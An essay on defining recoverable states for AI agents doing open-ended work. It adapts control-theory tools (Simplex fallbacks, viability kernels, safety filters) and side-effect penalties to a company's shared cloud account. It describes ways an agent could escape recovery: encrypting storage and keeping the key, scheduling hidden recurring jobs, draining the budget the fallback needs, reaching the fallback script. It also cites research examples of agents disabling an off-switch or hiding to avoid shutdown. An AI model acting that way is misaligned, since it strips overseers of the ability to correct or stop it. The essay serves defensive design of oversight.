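# Defining a recoverable set of world states for agents doing open-ended work

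## Recoverable states in control theory, and what open-ended work lacks

In control engineering, a recoverable state is a condition of a machine from which a trusted backup controller can still keep it from failing. The recoverable set contains all such states, and engineers use it to decide how much freedom to give a controller that nobody has been able to verify. While the machine is inside the set, the unverified controller may do anything, because the backup can still take over in time. Once the machine leaves the set, a takeover may no longer prevent failure. The best-known design based on this idea comes from industrial control software of the 1990s, and related designs now run in aircraft, robots and cars. Engineers can compute the set, or a cautious version of it, when a machine has few variables and its behavior follows known equations.

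AI agents raise the same problem in a less well-defined setting. An agent here is a program, usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out its own actions over hours or days. It may write software, run experiments or buy things, often with no fixed end point. The people who deploy it would like to know at any moment whether they could still put things right if they stopped it now. In effect, they are asking for a recoverable set, but it is far from obvious that anyone could define or estimate one for open-ended work.

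### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The design began as a response to factory staff's fear of changing their own software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department's process change that improved yield and quality on a pilot plant but never reached the production line. The technician who wrote the control programs had left, the last attempt to modify them had shut down the whole process, and the line manager did not want another attempt. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and act on the majority output. This didn't help with upgrades, because the majority outvotes an improvement made to a minority of the copies, and a bug introduced into the majority makes the system fail.

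In Simplex, the architecture that Lui Sha and his colleagues developed, the copies have different roles. A complex, unverified controller runs the plant (the system under control) nearly all the time, with a simple, verified controller as the fallback. A decision module monitors the plant and switches control to the fallback before the plant leaves the fallback's recoverable set. In one prototype, the plant was an inverted pendulum, and Sha and his colleagues invited audience members to insert any bugs they liked into the control program while it ran. They reported that the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

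The design is workable because the decision module doesn't have to judge whether a command is a good one. As Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the module often cannot tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but it can work out what state the command would put the plant in. It rejects the command if the fallback might not cope with that state, and otherwise accepts it. Sha's example in service is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate set of flight control laws for normal use and a secondary set derived from the older Boeing 747. Under the normal laws, the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the secondary laws can handle.

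The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then computed that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

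The plant keeps moving between checks, so the switch has to act early. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues have the decision module compute every state that the plant could reach before the next check, given the command just issued. The unverified controller keeps control only if none of those states is a failure and every state possible at the next check is recoverable. Safety follows by induction. The plant starts in a recoverable state. If it is recoverable at one check, then either both conditions hold and it is still recoverable at the next, or the fallback takes over from a state in which it is sure to succeed. The proof doesn't depend on how the unverified controller works, which is a large part of the design's appeal for anyone whose controller is a neural network.

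*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) uses a rule that takes less computation. It shrinks the recoverable set by the largest change possible in one control period and switches to the baseline controller when the state leaves the smaller set. It returns control to the advanced controller only when the state is safe by a margin of several periods, because otherwise control would switch rapidly back and forth between the two.

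### The four sets

Write x(k) for the state of the system at step k, u(k) for the action that whoever is in control takes, and d(k) for the disturbance, meaning anything else that changes the state. The system then evolves as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)), with d(k) always in some set D.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) uses this form for robots. The failure set F contains the states the system must never enter.

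A state is **admissible** if it lies outside the failure set: A = { x : x ∉ F }. Admissibility depends only on the current state, so a drone flying towards a wall too fast to avoid it is in an admissible state until it hits.

A state is **recoverable** if the fallback, taking over there, avoids failure and finishes its job. Call the fallback b, let C be the set of states that count as recovered, and let T be a deadline. Then

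R(b) = { x(0) : with u(k) = b(x(k)), and for every sequence of disturbances in D, x(k) ∉ F for k = 0, …, T, and x(T) ∈ C }.

Control engineers often set no deadline for recovery. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, require only that every future state be admissible once the fallback has started. Yang and colleagues set no time limit because they have no general bound on how long a fallback needs to overcome the plant's momentum. Since nobody can simulate an infinite future, Hobbs and colleagues check that the fallback avoids failure up to time T and ends in a small set of states where it can keep the system indefinitely, such as a vehicle at rest or a fixed-wing aircraft circling. This finite check is enough to establish that the system stays safe after T as well. The version with C and T has the same structure, but leaves open what C should be for a system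 with no natural resting place.

The **viability kernel** drops the named fallback and allows any way of acting:

Viab(F) = { x(0) : some way of acting keeps x(k) ∉ F for all k ≥ 0, for every sequence of disturbances in D }.

The **capture basin** of a target set C concerns arrival. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines it as the part of the state space from which the system can reach the target in finite time:

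Capt(C) = { x(0) : some way of acting brings x(k) into C at some finite k }.

The definition of the capture basin allows the system to pass through a failure on its way to the target. *The method of characteristics revisited* therefore adds a viable-capture basin, the set of states from which the system can reach the target before it leaves the permitted region. The recoverable set is the subset of these states from which one particular fallback does this on time under every disturbance allowed for.

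A recoverable set therefore always depends on the fallback, and changing the fallback changes the set even when the plant and the failure set stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety of this kind is a property of the system together with its controller and is undefined without one. The viability kernel doesn't depend on a particular fallback. For the same failure set and disturbances, it contains the recoverable set, because if the fallback b keeps the system out of F from some state, then at least one way of acting does so. This inclusion holds only if the fallback can keep the system in C indefinitely. For example, an aircraft that levels off in time, but has ten minutes of fuel and no runway in reach, has completed its recovery by the deadline and is still outside the viability kernel.

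*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the recoverable set of a fixed backup policy generally covers only part of the largest set in which safety is possible. One remedy is to keep several fallbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues do this for a path-following robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026). They choose among verified controllers as conditions change, which gives the unverified controller a wider area to work in.

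Even for one fallback controller, engineers seldom know the recoverable set exactly. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), a study of a neural-network controller, distinguishes the actual region from which the safe controller can recover, which is usually unknown, from the estimate that the monitor uses. Leaving recoverable states out of the estimate makes the monitor switch too soon and reduces performance, but including unrecoverable states can lead to the loss of the plant. Engineers therefore prefer a conservative estimate, which may be too small but contains no unrecoverable states.

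### A car, a wall and half a second

A car drives straight at a wall at 20 m/s, about 72 km/h, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, which gives 400/10, or 40 metres. Suppose the fallback is an emergency device that applies the brakes fully, but half a second passes between the decision to switch to it and the start of braking. The car covers another 10 metres in that time, so the fallback needs 50 metres to stop it.

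At 45 metres from the wall, the car is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable. The car needs 40 metres to stop and has only 35 left when the brakes begin to work, so it hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 35), or about 7 m/s.

The same state may well be in the viability kernel, because a driver whose foot is already on the pedal could stop with five metres to spare, and a car free to steer might go round the wall. If the delay is in the emergency device, it shrinks only that device's recoverable set, but if it is in the brakes themselves, it is part of the dynamics and no braking policy can save a car at 45 metres.

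The boundary also depends on the other terms of the definition. If a wet road can cut the deceleration to anything between 4 and 5 m/s², the fallback has to succeed in the worst case, so the car needs 60 metres instead of 50. The deadline matters too. On the dry road the car needs four and a half seconds to stop, so if recovery must finish within four, no state at 20 m/s is recoverable, however far away the wall is. The monitor must also switch to the fallback before the 50-metre mark. If it checks every tenth of a second and the unverified controller can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car could travel about 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s before the next check. The fallback needs about 51.4 metres from that speed, so the monitor has to hand over at roughly 53.4 metres.

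### Safety value functions and safety filters

A state is either in the viability kernel or outside it, but engineers usually determine which by computing a number. They choose a margin function g(x) that is negative inside the failure set and otherwise grows with the distance from it. For the car, g(x) can be the gap to the wall. The **safety value function** V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from x onwards if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as D allows. Hsu and colleagues describe the calculation as a game against an opponent who steers towards failure. The calculation starts with V = g at the end of the horizon and works backwards in time. At each step, it sets V(x) to the smaller of the present margin g(x) and the best next value the controller can secure against the worst disturbance. In the limit of a long horizon, the states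 with V(x) ≥ 0 make up the viability kernel. For the car at 45 metres, V is +5 with immediate braking on a dry road, and −5 if the delayed emergency device is the only permitted policy. Solving for V on a numerical grid becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables, which is one reason engineers settle for smaller sets or train neural networks to approximate the function.

A **safety filter** uses such a number while the system runs. When a task controller proposes an action, the monitor computes the worst value that the next state could have. If that value is zero or more, the action goes through unchanged. If it is negative, the filter substitutes the fallback's action. With V as the monitor and the best safety policy as the fallback, this is the least restrictive filter, because it overrides only actions that would take the system out of the viability kernel. Simplex works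 the same way but has a fixed fallback, so its set is smaller. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) extends the filter to AI systems that interact with people. In its example, a chatbot is helping a child prepare food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless by itself, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave, so the filter would change the initial advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The paper's theorem holds for any task policy and any fallback. If the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback would succeed, and people act within an assumed bound, the filter keeps the system out of the failure set from any starting state that passes the check. The guarantee still holds with a poor fallback, but the filter intervenes more often.

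The theorem is sound, and the difficulty has moved into its conditions. Before any of this machinery can run, the engineer needs five things, and the car has them all:

- **Variables.** Distance to the wall and speed are enough to predict what happens next.
- **Dynamics.** Speed changes by braking or acceleration, and distance changes by speed.
- **A bound on disturbances.** The road may be wet, but the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s².
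- **A failure set.** The distance to the wall falls below zero.
- **A fallback.** The emergency device brakes fully after half a second, and a stationary car stays where it is.

### An agent on a shared cloud account

Suppose the staff of a small company share one cloud account, a rented collection of machines, storage and access permissions. They assign an agent to improve a sales-forecasting model. It can write and run code, start machines, read and write the shared storage, install software packages from outside, and spend money up to a monthly limit. The work has no finished state, because each result suggests another experiment. Meanwhile, colleagues run their own jobs in the same account. As a fallback, the company has a script that revokes the agent's credentials, stops every machine the agent started, and restores the shared storage from the previous night's snapshot. The company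 partly has four of the five things the engineer needs, but it has almost no bound on disturbances.

**The variables are incomplete.** The provider's interface lists machines, files, permissions and charges. Hsu and colleagues require a state to contain enough information to predict the system's behaviour, and this listing does not. Suppose two copies of the account have identical listings, but in one of them the agent has printed an access key into a log file and an outsider has copied it. The two accounts have quite different futures, but the interface shows no difference between them. Sha and colleagues explicitly assumed that the states of the plant are observable. Bajcsy and Fisac instead run the analysis on the AI system's internal representation of the situation, which stands for all the world states compatible with what the system has seen. The mathematics still works, but the copied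 key affects the answer only if the representation includes the possibility that it was copied. The list of variables also grows as the agent works, with every new machine, file and permission, whereas the car's variables are position and speed throughout.

**The dynamics are only partly known.** The provider documents what happens when somebody stops a machine or deletes a file, so the effects of these single operations can be predicted much as the equations predict the car's motion. But in general nobody can write down the effect of a program the agent wrote a minute ago without running it. The agent can also change the dynamics themselves. If it has scheduled a job under the company's own credentials that starts new machines every night, the account will look quiet after somebody stops the current machines at noon, but the job will start more that night.

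Hsu and colleagues point out in a footnote that a model always exists, because one can set the next state equal to the disturbance and let the disturbance be any state. This model fits every possible history of the account, but it is useless. The disturbance can move the account from any state into the failure set in one step, so the recoverable set and the viability kernel are both empty. The company lacks a model that limits the disturbances enough to leave some states safe. The less it knows about the dynamics, the more disturbances the model must allow.

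**Open-ended work mostly lacks a bound on disturbances.** In aircraft collision avoidance, as Bajcsy and Fisac describe it, the analysis assumes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack, which are grounded in the physics of flight. Few such limits apply to what a colleague might do to the shared storage during the ten minutes in which the fallback script is running. The colleague might delete the snapshot. The maintainer of an outside package might publish a broken version, or the provider might reclaim a machine. Quotas and permissions bound some of these events, but only those that the account's owner can control. Bajcsy and Fisac include a predictive bound on human actions in their formulas, adjustable from every conceivable action down to reasonable behaviour, and suggest that a language model could help to generate the possibilities. But they don't supply a defensible value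 for the bound. If it allows for every conceivable action, almost no states count as recoverable, and if it assumes reasonable behaviour, the guarantee fails once somebody is careless. They list assurances under realistic models of people as an open problem.

**The failure set is partial.** The company can state some failures exactly, such as spending beyond the limit, losing the only copy of the customer records, or making those records public. Others are hard to list. If the purchasing department acts on a subtly wrong forecast for a month, that might be a failure or an ordinary mistake, depending on what follows. Bajcsy and Fisac expect the specification to come from several sources, including explicit rules set by designers, common sense extracted from a trained model, and feedback from the people affected. To support the use of common sense from a model, they give an example, which they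 call anecdotal, of GPT-4 recognising that a metal bowl in a microwave is dangerous. They also distinguish the true failure set from the one the AI system infers, and their guarantee covers only the inferred set. If the agent copies customer records into a public folder that it takes to be private, a filter that relies on the agent's own understanding of the account would not intervene.

**The fallback is partial too.** The company has a script, which is better than a plan to phone someone. Sha lists three requirements for a fallback: faults in the unverified component cannot corrupt it, it runs within its time limits, and it works despite every fault allowed for. The script is weak on the first requirement if the agent's permissions extend to the script or the snapshots. Stopping is also less neutral here than for a car, which stays parked. Halting a half-finished database rewrite can leave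 the database worse off than letting the job finish, and published records stay published after every machine is off. Restoring last night's snapshot erases whatever colleagues saved today. Whether the account has then recovered depends on the target set C. For the car, C is a standstill short of the wall, but nobody has yet written down what it is for this account.

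## Deciding what counts as recovery when there is no goal state

An agent that works without a goal state can still have a recoverable set, because the target of the fallback is separate from the goal of the work. An aircraft circling at a safe height has recovered from its emergency, although it is no nearer its destination. The company with the forecasting agent likewise has to say what state of the account counts as recovered, even if it never says when the experiments are finished.

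The viability kernel depends only on a failure set, so it needs no goal state and applies to endless experimentation as readily as to a single flight. A capture basin needs a target, but the target can be one simple resting state where the account can stay indefinitely, provided the fallback reaches it without a failure on the way.

The literature offers at least five ways to define that resting place, or to do without one, and they disagree about quite ordinary cases.

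### Exact return, and the colleague who saved a file in between

The simplest definition counts only a return to an earlier state x₀ as recovery, so the target set is C = {x₀}. Let reach(x, y) be the highest probability of ever getting from x to y, over all ways of acting. A state x is then recoverable if reach(x, x₀) = 1. The company's script follows this definition when it restores last night's snapshot.

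*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exactly restoring something an AI agent has changed. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A private file that only the agent touches can meet all three. In the paper's tests, saved copies of such files restored the original bytes every time.

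In some runs of the same tests, another person edited a text file after the agent had edited it. Restoring the saved copy then erased both edits, in all four versions of the file. A more cautious procedure, which restored the copy only if nobody had since changed the file, left the file alone and deferred. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the merge also deferred.

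In a database test, the agent created a table, and somebody later added a row to it. To undo the agent's action, the table was dropped, which also erased the row and left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted. Anyone who checked the recovery by comparing the database with its earlier state would have reported complete success. In a test with the version-control program Git, the command that moves a project back by one saved change removed a colleague's later change from the tip of the project's history and left the agent's in place.

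These are small synthetic cases with sequential edits, so they don't show how often such losses happen or what happens when two people write at once. But one counterexample is enough to refute a definition of recovery, and here restoring last night's account is the wrong target. The company wants roughly the account it would have now if the agent had done nothing and everyone else had carried on. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) calls this comparison state the inaction baseline. A three-way merge approximates it for files, but the idea fails in the same-line case. If a colleague has corrected a sentence that the agent wrote, there is no fact about what the colleague would have written without it, so somebody has to decide.

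Exact return is also a weak criterion for work that needs irreversible steps. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of making an omelette. Once the cook has broken an egg, the starting state is out of reach, so by this measure setting fire to the kitchen makes things no worse. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that had to collect coins in a grid, where pushing boxes against the walls was quicker but irreversible. Collecting a coin was also irreversible, so an agent rewarded for keeping the start reachable caused as many side effects as one without that reward, two per run with two boxes and three with three.

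### Listed failures and acceptable patterns

Recovery can also be defined without a target, as avoiding certain failures. A state is then recoverable if the fallback keeps the account out of the failure set F from then on, so that x(k) ∉ F for all k ≥ 0. This definition suits losses that the company can state exactly, such as overspending or publishing customer records, and it lets the account change in every other respect.

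A list of failures also allows some dismal outcomes. Suppose the fallback deletes everything in the account except the customer records, then closes it to all users. The company never overspends, loses a record or publishes one, but it is left without its code, forecasts or experiments. The designer could add those losses to the list, but would then have to anticipate every kind of damage. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) accept that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but they object to constraints as a general definition. I think most engineers would agree that a list of failures is necessary, but it describes only what recovery must not include.

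Open-ended work often has a rhythm even though it has no resting point. Jobs crash and restart, spending rises and falls, and a forecast sometimes arrives late. De Lara (2018), in *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience*, offers a definition that fits such work, by judging whole histories instead of single states. Let A be a set of acceptable histories, each recording both the states and the actions taken, which De Lara calls a recovery regime. The resilient states are then

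X(A) = { x : some strategy makes the histories that start at x belong to A, given the uncertainties }.

The strategy may respond to past events but not future ones, so nobody can claim resilience by assuming foresight. The set A can be almost anything. For example, it may require the state to settle at an equilibrium, to spend at most two steps outside a normal region, or to return to that region after a shock and stay there. In the last case, the recovery time is the earliest moment after which the state remains acceptable. Avoiding listed failures is the special case in which every step must be acceptable.

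A regime can also include a requirement that something happen at least once, such as a test of the backups each quarter. A rule that applies to one step at a time can't express this requirement in the original variables, but De Lara points out that adding a counter to the state makes it possible.

The weakness of a regime is that it can allow harmful actions. If the company tolerates two abnormal steps, the agent could twice send every customer a false invoice and then behave normally, and the history would still qualify. A regime therefore needs to be paired with a failure set. De Lara also concedes that the definition is so general that it is difficult to propose solution methods.

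### Keeping future tasks achievable

People mind a broken vase partly because they may want to put flowers in it later. Several methods for training agents start from this thought, and measure damage by what has become harder to do. Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, compares the present state x with a baseline state x′:

d(x; x′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max( reach(x′, y) − reach(x, y), 0 ).

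The sum is over every state y in the set S, and |S| is the number of states in S. reach(x, y) can also take time into account, as the highest expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is slightly below 1. The measure is zero if every state is at least as reachable from x as from the baseline. It is small for breaking an egg and large for burning down the kitchen, because the fire puts many more states out of reach.

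Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for something that somebody might want done. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action a in state x by

Σᵢ | Qᵢ(x, a) − Qᵢ(x, ∅) |,

where Qᵢ is the most reward of type i that the agent could still collect, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The auxiliary rewards need not include the one the designers really care about. In a small grid world, five randomly generated ones were enough to make the agent avoid side effects.

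The future-tasks method of the 2020 paper draws possible later tasks at random and rewards the agent for being able to complete them. The reward is proportional to Σᵢ F(i) E[γ^Nᵢ(x)], where F(i) is the probability of task i and Nᵢ(x) is the number of steps needed to complete it from state x. Exact return is the special case in which the only future task is to get back to the start. With many tasks and a suitable baseline, the agent avoided all side effects in the grid worlds small enough for exact calculation, including the two-box puzzle, where rewarding reversibility had not helped.

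These are all penalties or rewards for training, and they don't by themselves divide states into recovered and unrecovered. Adding a threshold would define the set of recovered states as C = { x : d(x; x′) ≤ ε }, for a chosen tolerance ε. The company would still have to choose x′, and the experiments show that this choice strongly affects the results.

- **The starting state.** In one simulated restaurant, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent penalised against the starting state takes the dish off the belt. In a shared account, the equivalent is an agent that stops colleagues from deleting their own files.
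- **Inaction since the start.** This avoids interference, but it can reward an agent for undoing its own useful work. An agent paid to rescue a vase from the end of a belt collected the reward and put the vase back, since the vase would have broken without it.
- **Inaction for the latest step only.** This removes the motive to put the vase back, but it can miss delayed harm. If an agent leaves a door open and the wind will knock over a vase, the broken vase soon becomes part of the baseline, and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

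The 2018 paper reports the best results with the latest-step baseline, while the 2020 paper recommends inaction since the start because of the open-door example. The later advice seems right for judging a recovery, since the company wants to know what the agent's whole run did to the account. The vase problem is also milder when judging a recovery. Relative reachability counts only losses, so a fallback may keep an improved forecasting model and still pass the test. Turner and colleagues also penalise gains, for a reason specific to training. An agent that hides to avoid being switched off gains ability compared with one that accepts it.

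Delay can defeat that safeguard too. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The penalty for disabling the switch should be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount they used, if the baseline is shutdown. But if the baseline is waiting one step, when the agent could still disable the switch, the penalty is only 1. The version of their agent that had no model of the future failed this test.

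Computation is a further obstacle. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is infeasible for a cloud account, and the exact future-tasks method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation cut side effects on that puzzle from three per run to about one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing Qᵢ with arbitrary scores. It lists three limits of the original penalty: it requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary reward, offers no principled way to set the penalty's strength, and guarantees nothing about the rate of violations.

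A more basic counterexample is an agent that encrypts the company's shared storage and keeps the key. Reach and Qᵢ both describe what the agent could do, so by these measures every future task remains achievable with one extra step, even though the staff can do almost nothing. To define recovery, these quantities have to be calculated for the staff, using the access and skills they actually have. The definition also needs weights, because a uniform average over millions of possible states could make the loss of the only customer database look small. The 2018 paper suggests learning weights from people.

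### Equal prospects in the long run

Mixing cream into coffee is irreversible, and nobody calls it a failure of recovery. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, uses this example to argue that recovery should concern value instead of return to a state. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends, perhaps with some chance, on the present state and action, and each step earns a reward. Let g*(x) be the highest average reward per step that an agent can earn over an unlimited future starting from x. Dai calls the process recoverable if

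max g*(x) − min g*(x) = 0,

taken over all states x. However badly things have gone, the best long-run prospects are then the same. This is a property of the whole environment, and most real accounts would fail it, since some state in them is surely hopeless. A version for single states would set C = { x : g*(x) ≥ g*(x₀) }.

Dai's definition works best when the agent has replaced something with an equally good substitute. If the agent rewrites the forecasting program in another language and deletes the old one, the change counts as a loss when recovery requires exact return, but not under Dai's definition.

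This definition is weak because it averages benefit over an unlimited future, so any temporary loss disappears. If the company goes without forecasts for 30 days, its average benefit falls by about 8% over the first year, by under 1% over ten years and by nothing in the limit. Two years without forecasts wouldn't lower the limit either. The company may not survive long enough for its average to recover, so this definition needs a deadline more than any of the others.

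Dai's treatment of resets shows how a definition of recovery can easily become empty. A reset here is an action that takes the system to its initial state with certainty and earns no reward, such as an engineer replacing a robot's worn parts. If resets are available in every state, every state's prospects are at least as good as the initial state's, because it is always possible to reset and start again. Every state then passes the single-state test, so the test excludes nothing. Dai therefore treats resets as outside help to be used sparingly and counts how many a learning agent uses.

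### From shelters to trenches

A yes-or-no definition of recovery doesn't distinguish states that persist on their own from states that need somebody's attention every day, a difference that matters to whoever is on call. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) divides states by this difference. The paper is about the Earth's climate and economy, and it uses the analogy of a boat on a river with a sunny side and a dark side. The boat drifts with the current unless somebody rows. Drifting represents the system's default behaviour, rowing represents whatever management can do, and the sunny side represents the states people find acceptable.

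For the forecasting account, default behaviour means that the agent is off and nobody intervenes, though scheduled jobs still run. Management means the actions staff can take. The account is acceptable while a forecast arrives each day, charges stay within the budget and no outsider holds the customer records.

| Class | What defines it | The forecasting account |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | The system stays acceptable by default. | The old forecasting program runs on schedule, and charges are far below the budget. |
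| Glade | The system needs management, which can bring it to a shelter without leaving the acceptable region. | Twelve of the agent's machines are still on. Charges will exceed the budget in nine days unless somebody switches them off. |
| Lake | Continued management can keep the system acceptable, but the way to a shelter leads through unacceptable states. | The daily forecast depends on the agent's new program, which crashes every night. An engineer can restart it each morning. Going back to the old program would mean two days without a forecast. |
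| Backwater | Continued management can keep the system acceptable, but no shelter is reachable. | The new program still crashes every night, and the old one is gone. |
| Trench | No acceptable state is reachable. | Outsiders have copied the customer records. |

The full scheme has other classes, including eddies, where the system can repeatedly return to acceptable states but can't stay in them, and abysses, from which it must eventually end up in a trench.

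In a lake, the company must choose between keeping conditions acceptable without interruption and eventually reaching safety. It can keep its daily forecast by restarting the program every morning, at the risk that one day nobody does. Or it can accept two days without a forecast and afterwards leave the account alone. Calculating which states are reachable can't settle this choice, because both options are possible and each gives up something different. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017), an early version of *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, distinguishes lakes where the choice can wait from those where it can't. If the cloud provider will delete the backup of the old program in fourteen days, the company has until then to decide. After that, the lake becomes a backwater,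 and the engineer has to keep restarting the program every morning permanently.

Stopping the agent with an off-switch leaves the account to its default behaviour, which is enough only in a shelter. In a glade, somebody must also do a few minutes' work, and in a backwater, somebody must keep working indefinitely. The viability kernel includes all three classes without distinguishing between them.

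The scheme needs adjusting before it fits the account. The failure set can't be the same as the unacceptable region, because the way out of a lake crosses the unacceptable region. Two days without a forecast are unwelcome but survivable, so they don't belong in the failure set. Trenches naturally do, and here the scheme partly helps with the problem of listing failures, because the company only has to say which states are unacceptable, and the dynamics determine which of those are permanent.

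The classes also need adjusting for larger disturbances. Heitzig and colleagues require each class to withstand very small disturbances, but an employee deleting a backup is not a small one. Their worked examples are also simple models with few variables, so for an account with thousands of files, the classes are more useful as questions to ask the staff than as regions to compute. The answers depend on which actions the staff count as available. If the company can hire a developer to write a reliable program, the state listed as a backwater in the table is a lake or even a glade.

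### What the company has to write down

The counterexamples leave four choices that no definition can make on the company's behalf.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on who has to recover it. The agent can recover encrypted storage that the staff cannot. Waghmare and Sufi always judge reversibility for a named actor, given the authority and tools that actor already has. If only an administrator who is on holiday can restore a file, the file isn't restorable for the engineer on duty.

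A capture basin requires only that the system reach its target in finite time, and a long-run average doesn't limit when the losses end. The company can set a deadline by requiring the worst case of De Lara's recovery time to fall below it.

The 2018 paper on relative reachability acknowledges that its measure counts the time needed to reach a state but not other losses along the way. De Lara's method of adding a counter to the state can also track such losses. If the counter records the money spent on recovery, the company can put any state where spending exceeds its limit into the failure set. The earlier definition of the recoverable set needs no other change.

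Defining recovery includes deciding which leftover differences are acceptable, because even careful restoration can leave traces. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, dropping a new table left behind an empty internal table that the database had created for counting rows. They distinguish restoration from compensation, in which the responsible person accepts a bounded difference. An empty table is easy to accept. A refund may also be acceptable, even though someone went without the money for weeks.

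With these choices made, the company can define C. In one version, the engineer on duty can use the script to bring the account to an acceptable state within four hours and for no more than $500. In that state, none of the agent's credentials or scheduled jobs still work. Every file keeps the changes that colleagues made while the agent was running, and where a colleague has edited the agent's text, both versions remain until the colleague chooses between them. The daily forecast runs for thirty days without attention. Each task on a list drawn up by the staff takes at most a tenth longer than it would have if the agent had never run. Log entries and empty tables may remain, and money already spent need not be recovered. No outsider may have copies of customer records. Because no fallback can retrieve such copies, publication of the records belongs in the failure set.

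## Fixing the fallback and the conditions it must survive

Under the company's definition of recovery, the engineer on duty has a script, four hours and $500. If any of these is missing, the account can be unrecoverable even though its files are the same as on a day when recovery would have worked. The engineer could restore the forecasting program in an hour on Tuesday afternoon, but with the same files and fault on Saturday, nobody would read the alert until Monday, long after the deadline.

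The state therefore has to include the means of recovery, so it becomes x = (w, m), where w is the condition of the account and m is what the fallback needs: valid credentials, unspent budget, intact backups, and staff who are at work and know the system. The agent can leave the recoverable set by changing m alone. If a restore costs $400 and the agent's experiments have used all but $300 of the month's spending limit, the restore will not go through, even though the agent has damaged nothing. Parts of m also change when nobody acts. Snapshots expire, and a password that lapses in an hour will stop working before a three-hour restore finishes.

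Authority also belongs in m, as with the file that only an absent administrator could restore. If the agent places a large order by mistake and only the purchasing manager may cancel it, recovery depends on whether that manager is at work.

### Stopping is an action

In the model, "stop the agent" is one of the values that u(k) can take, and it moves the account to a new state as any other action does. Suppose the agent has hired an outside service to label 50,000 customer comments at four cents each, and the company's script then revokes the agent's credentials and stops its machines. The script has disabled the only login that could cancel the labelling, which continues and costs up to $2,000. The provider still charges for the stopped machines' disks. The purchasing department is waiting for a forecast the agent promised by nine o'clock, and will order from last month's figures if none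 arrives. A better fallback would cancel the labelling first, then send a forecast from the old program, and revoke the credentials last.

As the shelters showed, stopping is enough only in some states. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe a beginner learning to fly a model helicopter, who stays low enough that shutting it down would land it safely. Higher up, shutting it down could wreck it. In a forerunner of the paper, they suggest that experienced pilots could specify the ranges of pitch, roll, position and speed from which a helicopter would land safely with its control shut down. Those ranges are an estimate of the recoverable set for a fallback that can only stop. The company could specify similar conditions for its agent: no outstanding orders, no jobs running elsewhere, no half-finished database rewrites. An agent confined to those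 states could do hardly any purchasing, which is a good reason to let the fallback do more than stop.

### The probability of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 paper is about robots exploring unfamiliar surroundings. The robot starts from a **home state** s₀ and follows an outbound policy πₒ, its plan for exploring. At a **recall time** τ somebody ends the experiment, and the robot switches to a **return policy** πᵣ. Nobody knows exactly how the surroundings behave, so the planner has a belief β, which assigns probabilities to different models P of what each action does. For a chosen safety level δ, the outbound policy is **δ-safe** if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

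E_β [ Pr( the robot gets back to s₀ | model P, πₒ until τ, πᵣ after τ ) ] ≥ δ.

For the company, πₒ is whatever the agent does, πᵣ is the fallback, and the target set C replaces s₀. The formula has no deadline, but Moldovan and Abbeel say their framework also supports requiring a return within a fixed number of steps.

The expectation averages over the models, the robot's position at the time of recall, and chance events on the way back, so δ-safety is weaker than it sounds. The paper informally explains it as being able to return with probability δ if somebody stops the policy at any time, but its calculations assume that recall is equally likely at every step. Suppose that for one step in a hundred, the agent is in the middle of a database rewrite that only it can finish. A random recall would interrupt the rewrite 1% of the time, so the agent passes at δ = 0.98. But staff usually stop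 an agent because something looks wrong, and that is more likely to happen during the rewrite than at other times. A shared account needs the stricter condition that the fallback succeed with probability δ at every possible recall time.

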